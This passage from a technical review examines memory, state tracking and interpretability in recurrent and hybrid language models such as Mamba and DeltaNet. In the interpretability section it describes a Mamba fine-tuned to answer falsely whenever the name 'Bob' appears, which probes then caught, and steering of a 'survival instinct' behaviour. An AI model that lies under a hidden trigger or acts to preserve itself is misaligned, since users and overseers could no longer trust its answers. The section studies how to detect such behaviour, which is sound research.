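| RWKV-7 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Guessing gives 1.9%. The attention network shows that the task is learnable, and four pairs are too few to fill the state. Gradual forgetting doesn't fit the results either, because it would have produced better scores on the shortest sequences than on the longest. Boesch and Wee attribute the results to the distractors overwriting the pairs. To avoid this, the network must learn to store the pairs and ignore the distractors, but a single question at the end of each sequence gives it hardly any training signal about what to store.

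They tested this by changing only the training, replacing the fixed long gap between the pairs and the question with gaps of every length from zero up. With four questions per sequence, this raised the number of successful runs (above 80% accuracy) from one in ten to six in ten. With one question per sequence and varied gaps, seven in ten succeeded, and several of them scored 100%. So the same network with the same state can solve the task, but whether it learns to depends partly on luck. At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the gap grew at a set pace, and all six succeeded when it grew only while the network's accuracy stayed above 60%.

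These networks are very small, and the paper is a preliminary report that has not been peer reviewed. Boesch and Wee say that in a companion study the same kind of schedule also worked on language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they had converted from attention to recurrence. In three runs at the smaller size, accuracy reached 94% to 99%. But every converted model that had learned the task fell back to chance when the pairs used tokens outside its training range, so the models had learned to look up those particular tokens rather than text in general.

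### A larger state in a model of a maze

Laird and Clark (2025), in *On Memory*, report another result that is sometimes relevant to the question of size. They studied world models, networks that predict what an agent will see next from what it has seen and done. In a maze with randomly coloured walls, the model was given the images from part of a route, then had to predict those for the next 10, 20 or 50 steps without seeing them. Its main part was a transformer that had access to only nine recent frames, so anything older had to come from an added memory.

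Laird and Clark increased the state dimension of one of these memories, a Mamba layer, from 512 to 2,048. They either fed its output to the transformer as extra tokens or added it to the transformer's internal values. The scores below measure how similar the predicted images are to the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Memory | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 512, extra tokens | 0.748 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
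| State 2,048, extra tokens | 0.713 | 0.601 | 0.412 |
| State 512, added | 0.691 | 0.550 | 0.328 |
| State 2,048, added | 0.682 | 0.593 | 0.294 |
| No added memory (main comparison) | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.539 |

Laird and Clark conclude that quadrupling the state did not improve recall, although in their figures the larger state did better at 20 steps with both methods. Neither result is strong evidence, because a difference of a few hundredths could easily be chance. In the main comparison, the first setup in the table averaged 0.694 at ten steps, with a standard error of 0.063.

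In most cases the model did worse with the added memory than without it, so the network had not learned to use it well, and more space would probably not fix that. Training may be the reason here too. Laird and Clark cut off the gradient at the end of every ten-frame window, so training never directly rewarded storing information in one window for use in a later one.

A matrix memory with the same training did better. When Laird and Clark added its output to the transformer's values, it scored 0.760, 0.699 and 0.584. They suggest the matrix helps because a query can combine all its dimensions, while the Mamba state keeps each channel separate. But their matrix memory also has different gates, and they did not test the two differences separately.

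### When the state collapses

A state that starts with spare room can lose it as the model reads. Zhang and colleagues found this in Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer design in which the model selects which coordinates of a key to use when erasing. The model uses only the selected coordinates to look up what to erase, but subtracts the result along the whole key. If the two directions differ, erasing can make the memory larger. For example, suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8), the model selects only the first coordinate, and the memory contains (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the key. The lookup gives 0.48, and subtracting 0.48 times the key leaves (0.512, −0.984), which is 11% longer than before.

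Over thousands of tokens these increases can multiply. Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64,000 tokens, and three of eight pretraining runs ended in numerical failure. When they replayed the text that caused one of the failures, the state grew until its numbers overflowed at token 52,736. Well before that, its stable rank had fallen to about 1, meaning that nearly everything in the matrix pointed in a single direction and it could no longer keep many pairs apart. Another model finished training with a normal loss although some numbers in its state had exceeded 10³⁶, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

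The fix applies the selection equally to the lookup and the subtraction, so that erasing can never enlarge the state. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model without attention, this raised the average score on RULER, a set of long-context tests, by 6.8 points at 128,000 tokens without increasing the size of the matrix.

### Hybrid models keep some attention

Better training and better update rules make better use of a fixed state, but they don't remove the copying bound. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that once a recurrent layer has folded a token into its state, the model can't retrieve that token individually. The usual remedy is a hybrid model.

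Kimi-Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about three recurrent layers for every attention layer. If all 27 layers used the same compressed attention, its cache would take up 31,104 bytes per token, or 3.98 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Only seven do, so the cache and the fixed state together take up 1.07 gigabytes, 73% less. The saving approaches 74% as the text gets longer. Other models have an even smaller share of attention layers. According to Zhou, Jamba has about one for every seven Mamba layers, and Nemotron-H replaces 92% of its attention layers with Mamba-2.

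A few attention layers can be enough for lookup because each can access every earlier token. Zhou tested this with four-layer networks on sequences of 32 tokens. With only Mamba layers, the network recalled one pair. Replacing one layer with attention raised this to seven, and replacing two raised it to ten, the most that fit in the sequence. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since the pure Mamba network had hardly learned the task.

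In a large hybrid, the recurrent layers can't take over the lookup of earlier text from the attention layers when the text is long. Kimi-Linear has 640 state matrices, each with room for 128 perpendicular keys. A text of 128,000 tokens has a thousand times more tokens than one matrix has room for keys, so each matrix has to skip, merge or overwrite most of them. The recurrent layers can still carry the topic, the style and a limited number of facts, but the model has to rely on its attention layers when a user asks for an arbitrary sentence from far back.

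Some hybrids, such as Griffin and Samba, limit attention to a window of recent tokens. Their memory stays bounded, and they can look up exact text within the window. Information from older text is available only if the recurrent state has stored it, so the copying bound applies in full, with the window counted as part of the state.

Putting the question before the text is a simpler remedy that needs no attention layers. *Just Read Twice* (Arora et al., 2024) showed that recurrent language models make up most of their disadvantage in recall if they see the question first, for instance because the user repeats the whole prompt. The model then has to store only what it needs for the answer. This doesn't help if the model has to copy the entire text, or if the questions come up one by one in a long conversation.

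Developers have mostly chosen hybrids. Tan and colleagues surveyed 59 model releases from 14 families, up to September 2026, and found that mixing types of layer has become more common. Among 11 of the strongest models with public weights, direct retrieval of individual tokens was still a regular part of the design. They do not claim that attention makes these models strong.

Attention layers also don't prevent failures in the recurrent part of a hybrid. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Gated DeltaNet-2, five of eight hybrid training runs ended in numerical failure, compared with two of eight for models without attention. These are too few runs to show that hybrids are less stable, but they do show that a growing cache can't keep a model working once numbers in its recurrent state have overflowed.

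## Tracking a changing state: the permutation tests

A model that copies a text needs a state large enough to hold it. State tracking, which means updating a record of something as each new input changes it, can be hard even when there is very little to store. For example, five objects in a row can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so recording the current order takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Many networks with far larger states still get the order wrong after enough shuffles.

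### A shuffle by hand

Objects A to E start in positions 1 to 5. The left half of the table shows three swaps, and the right half shows the same swaps with the first two in the opposite order.

| Swap | Result | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E | Positions 3 and 5 | A B E D C |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A | Positions 1 and 3 | E B A D C |
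| Positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A | Positions 2 and 4 | E D A B C |

Object A ends in position 5 on the left and position 3 on the right, so a network that only counts how often each swap occurred can't determine where A ends. Parity is easier because it depends only on the total number of 1s.

A network can still track three objects by keeping totals. It tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, uses this to decide whether each rotation counts as a step forwards or backwards, and adds up the steps. Four objects need one more stage of this kind, and tracking five or more can't be divided into such stages. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as its model problem because any other state-tracking task in the same complexity class can be converted into tracking five objects.

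### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, argued that common state space models can't solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length. Each layer of these models updates its state by

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

The current state is a sum of terms, each an earlier input multiplied by all the later matrices $A$. In S4, an early state space model, $A$ is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, $A$ changes with the input but is diagonal, so multiplying two of these matrices only requires multiplying their matching diagonal entries. A parallel machine can compute either product in a fixed number of rounds, however long the sequence is. The class of problems it can solve this way is called TC⁰, and earlier work had placed everything that transformers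 can compute in the same class.

The five-object problem is among the hardest in a larger class, NC¹, in which the number of rounds may grow with the logarithm of the length. If a fixed number of rounds were enough for this problem, it would be enough for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The result depends on that assumption, and also on the assumption that the number of bits per value grows no faster than the logarithm of the length.

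The result doesn't establish how long a sequence a particular model can handle. Merrill and colleagues tested this by training networks on three problems with 60 possible states each and looking for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, both on the even permutations of five objects and on another problem where order matters but that belongs to TC⁰. The complexity argument can't explain why they needed more layers on the TC⁰ problem. Either these designs can compute only part of TC⁰ or training doesn't find the solution.

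### Parity needs a negative number and a swap needs a reflection

A linear recurrence can solve parity with a state of one number and a matrix of size 1 × 1:

$$A(0) = 1,\quad h_t = h_{t-1}; \qquad\qquad A(1) = -1,\quad h_t = -h_{t-1} + 1$$

Starting from 0, each 1 in the input switches the state between 0 and 1. A positive multiplier can't do this. With 0.5 in place of −1, a run of 1s gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 until rounding makes successive values identical. With a multiplier of 1, the state counts the 1s, so it needs more and more bits, and the output function has to compute whether a large number is odd.

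Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that a linear recurrence with finite precision, using matrices of any size, can't solve parity at every length if all the eigenvalues in every layer are zero or positive. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector that it keeps on the same line. Most designs had this restriction because they confined their multipliers to the range from 0 to 1. Widening the range to run from −1 to 1 removes the restriction without extra computation.

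In DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, the matrix is $I - \beta k k^\top$ with a key $k$ of length 1. Its eigenvalue along the key is $1-\beta$, so doubling the allowed range of $\beta$ lets the eigenvalue reach −1. The matrix is then a reflection, and with the right key it swaps two objects:

$$k = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

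With the old maximum of $\beta = 1$, the four entries in the top left corner would all be 0.5. Both positions would then hold the average of the two objects, so the information about which object was in which position would be lost.

Rotating three objects takes two reflections, each of which swaps a pair. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A. A shuffle that moves $m$ objects takes at most $m-1$ swaps, so four reflections are enough for any shuffle of five. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a layer that applies several reflections for each token.

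Reflections keep the recurrence linear, which matters for the cost of training. Two linear updates combine into one before anyone knows the state:

$$A_2(A_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process $n$ tokens in about log₂ $n$ rounds. Combining two diagonal 64 × 64 matrices takes 64 multiplications, while combining two full ones takes 64³ = 262,144 by the standard method. Products of a few reflections fall between the two. DeltaProduct handles each reflection as an extra step, so using four reflections per token makes the recurrence four times as long and increases the running time in proportion.

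The experiments mostly matched the theory. When Grazzi and colleagues limited the five-object task to single swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned it fully, while a five-layer version without negative eigenvalues worked only slightly beyond the training length of 32. When they allowed every shuffle, no DeltaNet or Mamba model got a whole sequence of 30 right. Spreading each shuffle over four tokens, which gives the layer four reflections, let the five-layer DeltaNet follow about 50 shuffles. Mamba did badly in every version, even with negative eigenvalues, because its matrices are diagonal.

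DeltaProduct learned to track permutations of three objects with one layer when it used two reflections per token. With one reflection per token, it needed three layers, although Siems and colleagues had proved that two layers can suffice.

### Errors that a linear update can't correct

A network that can represent the right update may still fail to repeat it a thousand times. Suppose a small error moves the parity state from 0 to 0.1. The next two 1s in the input take it to 0.9 and back to 0.1, so the error never shrinks.

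Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that every affine recurrence has this problem. In an affine recurrence, the input alone determines both the matrix and the added term, which covers Mamba, DeltaNet and DeltaProduct. The proof takes a series of inputs that leaves every arrangement as it was, such as the same swap done twice. Its total effect on the state has the form $F(h) = Ah + b$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the vectors that represent two arrangements. If the network is exact, then $F(c_1) = c_1$ and $F(c_2) = c_2$, and subtracting gives

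$$A(c_1 - c_2) = c_1 - c_2$$

So $A$ leaves the difference between any two arrangements unchanged, which the network needs in order to keep them apart. But an error that pushes the state from $c_1$ towards $c_2$ lies in the same direction as the difference between them, so $A$ preserves the error too. A nonlinear update can avoid this by pulling any state near $c_1$ back to $c_1$ and any state near $c_2$ back to $c_2$.

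A trained network is never exact, so each repetition adds a little error. If the two closest arrangements are a distance $M$ apart and each repetition adds an error of $\eta$ in the same direction, the total error reaches half that distance after about $M/(2\eta)$ repetitions. With $M = 1$ and $\eta = 0.005$, that is 100 repetitions.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequence on which accuracy was at least 90%, first for networks with one layer and then for those with two. "None" means training failed.

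| Network | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | none / 60 | none / 60 | none / none |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | none / 100 | none / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Gates set by the input only | Affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
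| Plain recurrent network (tanh) | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Gates set by the input and the state | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Many of the affine networks passed parity, which is a weak test of error correction. Each 1 reverses the sign of the error, so a constant error in the update for a 1 cancels out at every second 1. The state therefore stays close enough to 0 or 1 to read, even though the network has not corrected anything.

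Other measurements support the explanation. When the researchers added noise to the state at step 20, the nonlinear networks reduced the noise by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The Mamba variants also reduced it, but only because everything in their states fades, including the correct information. The researchers also measured the ratio of the spread among states for the same arrangement to the distance between states for different arrangements. The time at which this ratio reached one half predicted well how long a network could track three objects (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales), though the networks usually failed later, when the ratio was close to 1.

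The type of nonlinearity also matters. Several common functions that act on individual values or pairs of values worked for up to 1,000 steps, but rescaling the whole state vector after each update failed.

The table shows the best result from many training settings and three random seeds, and the tests stop at three objects. One affine network also reached 1,000 steps on that task. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a network can stay accurate for the whole test if its errors grow slowly enough compared with the distance between arrangements.

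### The running state of a transformer moves up through the layers

A transformer can't keep updating a state indefinitely. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) attributes this to where the model can store a running state. Each layer reads only from the layers below it, at the current token and at earlier ones. If layer 5 computes the state after one swap, layer 6 is the first layer that can apply the next swap. The state moves up at least one layer with every update until it reaches the top. Looped transformers apply the same layers several times, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

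The model can avoid this step-by-step route by combining updates in a different order. For parity, the first layer can work out whether each pair of symbols contains an odd number of 1s, the second can combine the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Ten layers then cover 1,024 symbols, and 20 cover about a million. The same grouping works for shuffles, because two neighbouring shuffles always combine into one. A number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the length is therefore enough for both tasks, so at the lengths people test, a lack of layers often can't explain a failure by itself. Mozer and colleagues note that the proofs show only that such solutions exist, and training may not find them.

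Information in a late layer can also be out of reach of earlier layers that need it. In one example from Mozer and colleagues, a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced footwear advice for a river bank, then a statement that this bank very likely had a cash machine. Earlier experiments on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, suggest why. Its deep layers represented the bank as a river bank, but its shallow layers, which are the first to process later words, had no access to that interpretation. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs, and they say that newer models make this mistake much less often.

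Transformers do well despite these limits because they can often look up the answer instead of tracking the state. If a story gives a person's new location each time they move, the model only has to find the latest one. The model can also write down intermediate results, which returns a state from the top layer to the input.

### Several updates for every input

*Thinking While Listening* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) uses a nonlinear update and gives up some of the efficiency of parallel training. Its fast-slow recurrent model carries a fixed-size state and never resets it during a sequence. The same layer updates the state several times for each input, so the state can settle before the next input arrives.

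One test used strings with 30 types of bracket and up to five open at once. After each symbol, the model had to predict the bracket that would close the latest open one. There are about 25 million possible lists of up to five open brackets, so an exact solution needs 24.6 bits of memory. Training used 10,000 random strings of at most 40 symbols. The harder test strings open a few brackets and then repeatedly open and close one more pair, so the model has to keep the earlier brackets in memory throughout. On these strings, an LSTM, a transformer and Mamba-2 fell to 50%, which is chance, as length increased. The fast-slow model stayed near 100% up to 2,560 symbols.

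In a separate test, the model from the training run that had done best kept about 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 100,000 symbols, 2,500 times the training length. The paper describes this ratio as four orders of magnitude in one place and two in another. The test covered only this one selected run, so it doesn't show how reliably training produces such a model.

A maze task shows more clearly what the repeated updates contribute. The model saw a maze through a small moving window and then had to give the shortest path. It trained on 19 × 19 mazes, and the table shows how often it solved 39 × 39 mazes.

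| Processing for each view of the maze | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| One update | 30.6% |
| Four updates | 59.5% |
| Five updates | 61.2% |
| Eight updates | 67.3% |
| Sixteen updates | 67.3% |
| Five different layers, once each | 50.9% |

Reusing one layer five times worked better than using five separate layers, although the scores varied considerably between runs for the separate layers.

The bracket model's state was also fairly easy to inspect. It has two recurrent layers, and when Takashiro and colleagues plotted the state of the second in a few dimensions, the points formed groups according to how many brackets were open. Mamba's states formed an overlapping cloud. The plots don't show whether the model uses these groups, since nobody tested this by changing the state. Takashiro and colleagues also report that the model runs more slowly than standard designs and depends on its random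 starting weights. They tested it on brackets, mazes and small grid games, so we don't know whether it can follow five shuffled objects.

### From permutations to code and stories

The permutation tests best predict performance on problems where the text states every change and the model must give the result without writing intermediate steps. Merrill and colleagues showed that such problems can occur in chess, code and stories. A fixed sequence of 12 chess moves can swap two pieces, so a model that could track every possible game, written as starting and ending squares, could also track five objects as they are shuffled. The same holds for Python programs that swap list entries and for stories in which people trade coins. These are worst cases. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier, and at least one published test of tracking objects in text is not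 hard in this sense.

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned shuffles of five variables into Python sessions with occasional print statements. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer. Its accuracy on simple swaps fell quickly as the print statements became rarer, and it did not learn full shuffles. They then trained three models of 280 million parameters from scratch, a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, with and without negative eigenvalues. Only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables in all five runs and continued to do so on longer sessions.

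In the successful DeltaNet, only one head, in layer 12, consistently set $\beta$ to 2, the value that makes a reflection. When the researchers reduced the range of $\beta$ in that head, accuracy fell sharply, while doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference. The intervention shows which head tracks the variables, but not how that head encodes each order.

Hybrid models can combine tracking with lookup. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested small models on a task that required following changing pointers and then using them to look up a bit. A hybrid with negative eigenvalues did well on this task and on each skill separately. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid could still recall stored items but was much worse at tracking and at the combined task. The paper's main model has 7 billion parameters and, according to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention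 Decoders* (2026), uses Gated DeltaNet in place of most attention layers.

The gains are smaller on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, with and without negative eigenvalues. Those with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematics better but did slightly worse on the general validation text. At 340 million parameters, the average score on common language benchmarks was 45.8 with negative eigenvalues and 46.1 without. The gains may be smaller because changes in ordinary text are often simple or spread over several tokens, so a model rarely needs a complicated update at a single token.

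Real code also contains changes that a reader can't see, such as a program swapping two variables if a random number is below 0.5. A model should then give each order a probability of 0.5. If a print statement reveals the original order, the model has to set the other order's probability to zero and raise the remaining one to 1. A linear update can set a value to zero, but it can't divide by the total, because the total depends on the state. The remaining value therefore stays at 0.5 after the first round and halves with each further round, falling to about one millionth after 20. Siems and colleagues prove that this kind of decay can occur in linear recurrences, while a nonlinear network can rescale its state at every step. Shuffles with fully visible swaps don't test this, so a linear model that passes them may still lose track of the variables in a real program.

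## Reading the memory of Mamba

An inspector can go through a transformer's cache token by token to see what it has kept from a text. Mamba has only its bounded state. This could help the inspector, because there is only one place to look and intervene, but it could also make the memory harder to read, because the model adds many tokens into the same numbers, so no number belongs to a single token.

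### One Mamba layer

A Mamba layer runs many channels side by side. Each channel carries a short vector $h$ and updates it by

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state to keep, $\bar B_t$ sets what to write, and $C_t$ sets what to read. The layer computes all three from the current token. One gate value, $\Delta_t$, controls both keeping and writing. When it is large, the layer erases most of the old state and writes the new token strongly. When it is near zero, the token leaves the state almost unchanged. A short convolution comes before the recurrence.

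Mamba's state can be large. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model of the newer Mamba-2 design, which has 56 layers with 128 heads each. Each head has a 64 × 128 state matrix, so the full state contains 58.7 million numbers, or 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits per number.

### Transformer tools that still work

The first studies mostly tested whether existing tools would work on Mamba, and mostly found that they did. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to give false answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correct answers when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best method scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.75 for a transformer of similar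 size, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the probes could often recover the correct answer when the model gave a false one. But on two of the eleven tasks, they did little better than chance in both models.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) examines where a Mamba model of the same size stores facts it learned in training. The researchers gave it prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the subject with one that has a different answer (Pelé), and then restored one internal vector at a time from the original run. Across 400 facts, the vectors that mattered most were at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Pythia-2.8b, a transformer, showed a similar pattern. A small change to a single weight matrix could also replace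 a fact in the model, for instance so that it named Emmanuel Macron as the president of England.

These results show little about how to read a bounded memory. The probes and most of the restorations used the residual stream, a running vector that each layer adds to and passes to the next. Transformers have one too. The edits changed Mamba's weights, which store what it learned in training, and not its memory of the current text.

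### Steering through the state and its gates

Paulo and colleagues also tried to change behaviour by changing the state. They computed the difference between a model's average internal values on multiple-choice answers that showed a certain behaviour, such as a survival instinct, and on answers that did not. Adding this difference to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. Adding the corresponding difference to the recurrent state also changed behaviour, both in Mamba and in RWKV-v5 7b, another recurrent language model. Doing both at once usually had only slightly more effect, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

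The state does offer one practical advantage. The usual method adds the vector at every token, but Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's state only once, just before its reply, and it told a story about dogs in French. They give a few such stories and no success rate. Language and tone are also properties of a whole text, so these stories don't show that anyone can find and change one stored fact.

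A more recent paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), reports that steered Mamba models consistently outperformed unsteered ones. Its strongest variants combine several changes that the paper did not test separately.

Yarden and colleagues intervened more precisely, at the gates that control writing to memory. They gave Mamba-2 models a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model only has to keep that number, which is ten random digits, or 33 bits. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books.

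To find out why, Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the word "target" into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word, and copying the values in the other direction lowered accuracy. Multiplying the original gate values by a large enough factor raised accuracy to nearly 100%, and shrinking them lowered it to nearly zero. So the state had room for the number, but the model often didn't write it strongly enough.

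The reason appears to be timing. A probe could reliably tell the right entry from the others in the token's internal vector after one or two layers with the extra word, but only after nearly ten without it. The gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. By then the digits had already passed through some of the layers where better gate values would have helped. A 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 trained for code showed similar trends.

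This is good evidence that a recurrent model offers an effective place to intervene, but the researchers had to know in advance which ten tokens mattered. They also intervened while the model was writing the digits into its state, rather than editing them afterwards. Reading the state was harder. In a version of the task with 20 possible professions in place of phone numbers, they trained a linear probe on each layer's full state. One layer's state holds 1,048,576 numbers, so each probe needs about 21 million weights.

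### An attention matrix for three tokens

In a transformer, researchers can look up how much weight the model gave to each earlier token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived a similar quantity for Mamba by writing out the recurrence in full. In one channel, the weight of token $j$ in output $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i\,(\bar A_i \cdots \bar A_{j+1})\,\bar B_j$$

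Suppose the channel's state is a single number and the model reads three tokens:

| Token | Input | Keep | Write | Read | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The implicit attention matrix is then

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.8&1.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row divides the last output among the tokens. Token 1 contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, token 2 contributes 4.8 and token 3 contributes 2, which add up to 10. This division is exact, but we need the whole input to compute the matrix, because the state alone doesn't determine the contributions. With the same factors, the inputs 2, 4 and 2 also end in a state of 5 and an output of 10, but the contributions are 1.6, 6.4 and 2.

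The matrix also doesn't show how a token affects the other tokens' contributions. Subtracting token 2's contribution would leave an output of 5.2. But if we delete token 2 and run the channel again, the output is 8.4, because token 2 had also halved what remained of token 1. In a real model, changing a token also changes the factors themselves.

Real layers produce far too many of these matrices to look at. Each channel has one for every number in its vector, and if we add the matrices up, positive and negative weights can cancel. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about $100N$ times as many matrices as a transformer layer, where $N$ is the length of the vector. *LaTIM* (2025) notes that a 370-million-parameter Mamba has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, so each text produces 49,152 matrices even after we add up those within each channel.

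Ali and colleagues tested averaged maps on image classifiers by blacking out the parts of each image that the map marked as most relevant. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly. Average accuracy fell to 17.3% with Mamba's raw maps and 20.7% with a transformer's. With a more refined method, it fell to 16.6% for Mamba and 15.4% for the transformer. The researchers warn that these scores can't be used to tell which model is easier to explain. They also compared maps from a small Mamba language model and a small transformer one by eye, and found them similar.

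Sharma and colleagues also had trouble using these weights to cut the link between two tokens. In a transformer, they could do this by setting one attention score to minus infinity. In Mamba, they subtracted the earlier token's contribution from the later token's result, but the model could often still use information from the earlier token. The convolution had already mixed that token into the next three, and a nonlinear function after the convolution made it hard to calculate how much to remove. They had to block a token's influence on all later tokens at once, which is a much cruder test.

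Later work has extended the method. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the convolution and the layer's output gate to the matrix and also covers Mamba-2. *LaTIM* rearranges the computation to measure each token's total contribution. Neither method recovers the tokens from the state itself.

### Where a key meets its value

If a text contains "A 2 C 3" and the model later has to answer "3" when it sees C, it must at some point join C to 3. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) traced where this happens in small two-layer models. (Simran Arora led the *Zoology* study.) They replaced the relevant key with a different token, which ruined the answer, and then restored the original internal vector at one position, just before the second layer. If the right answer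 returned, that position must already have held the missing information. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for the widest models, with 32 pairs.

| Model | Original | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
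| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the attention model, the first layer joined the key to the value at the value's position, and the second layer used this pairing to look up the answer. In Mamba, the answer was already present at the question's position by the end of the first layer. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, used the same method as the attention model, so a bounded state does not by itself determine which method a model uses.

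In Mamba's first layer, the convolution joined keys to their values, and the recurrent state only handled retrieval. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the convolution carried the key's information to the *next* key. In "A 2 C 3", the model would therefore link A to 2 while it reads C, so an inspector would need to look for the pair at C rather than at 2.

How Mamba joined a key to its value also depended on the task. When Arora and colleagues used tree-structured sequences, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, a Mamba without convolutions still reached 93.4%. It joined the two at the value's position, as attention does.

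### Unpacking the state

A state can look meaningless and still hold facts that we can recover exactly. Suppose we store the value "red", (0.8, 0.6), under the key (0.6, 0.8), and the value "blue", (0.6, −0.8), under the key (0.8, −0.6). Adding the two outer products gives

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.28\\-0.28&0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

Every number here mixes both facts. For example, the 0.28 is 0.64 from "red" minus 0.36 from "blue". But if we compute $v^\top S k$ for each value $v$ and key $k$, we get 1 for the two stored pairs and 0 for the other two.

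Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, read the memory of a simplified one-layer Mamba trained on associative recall. Its raw state had no clear pattern, but the stored pairs appeared when they used the model's weights to project the state onto the vocabulary, with a column for every possible key and a row for every possible value. This may also explain why Larson's linear probes failed on a matrix that held its pairs. The answer depends on both the state and the question, and a probe given only the state lacks the key to look up.

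So an inspector who knows which directions to use can still read many facts packed into the same numbers. In the Sokoban network, the grid layout helped in a similar way. The projection can't recover where in the sequence a fact came from. In the simplified model, a pair that occurs twice doubles the value of its cell in the table and leaves no record of either position. A key-value cache does keep positions, but its entries also hold information about other tokens. In the attention models that Arora and colleagues studied, for example, the vector at the value's position also carried the key.

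Koren and colleagues also come closest to testing how readability depends on state size. They trained models with many combinations of $D$, the numbers used to represent a token, and $N$, the numbers used for a key inside the state. Their theory predicts that reliable recall of $n$ pairs from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens requires

$$D N \propto n \log V$$

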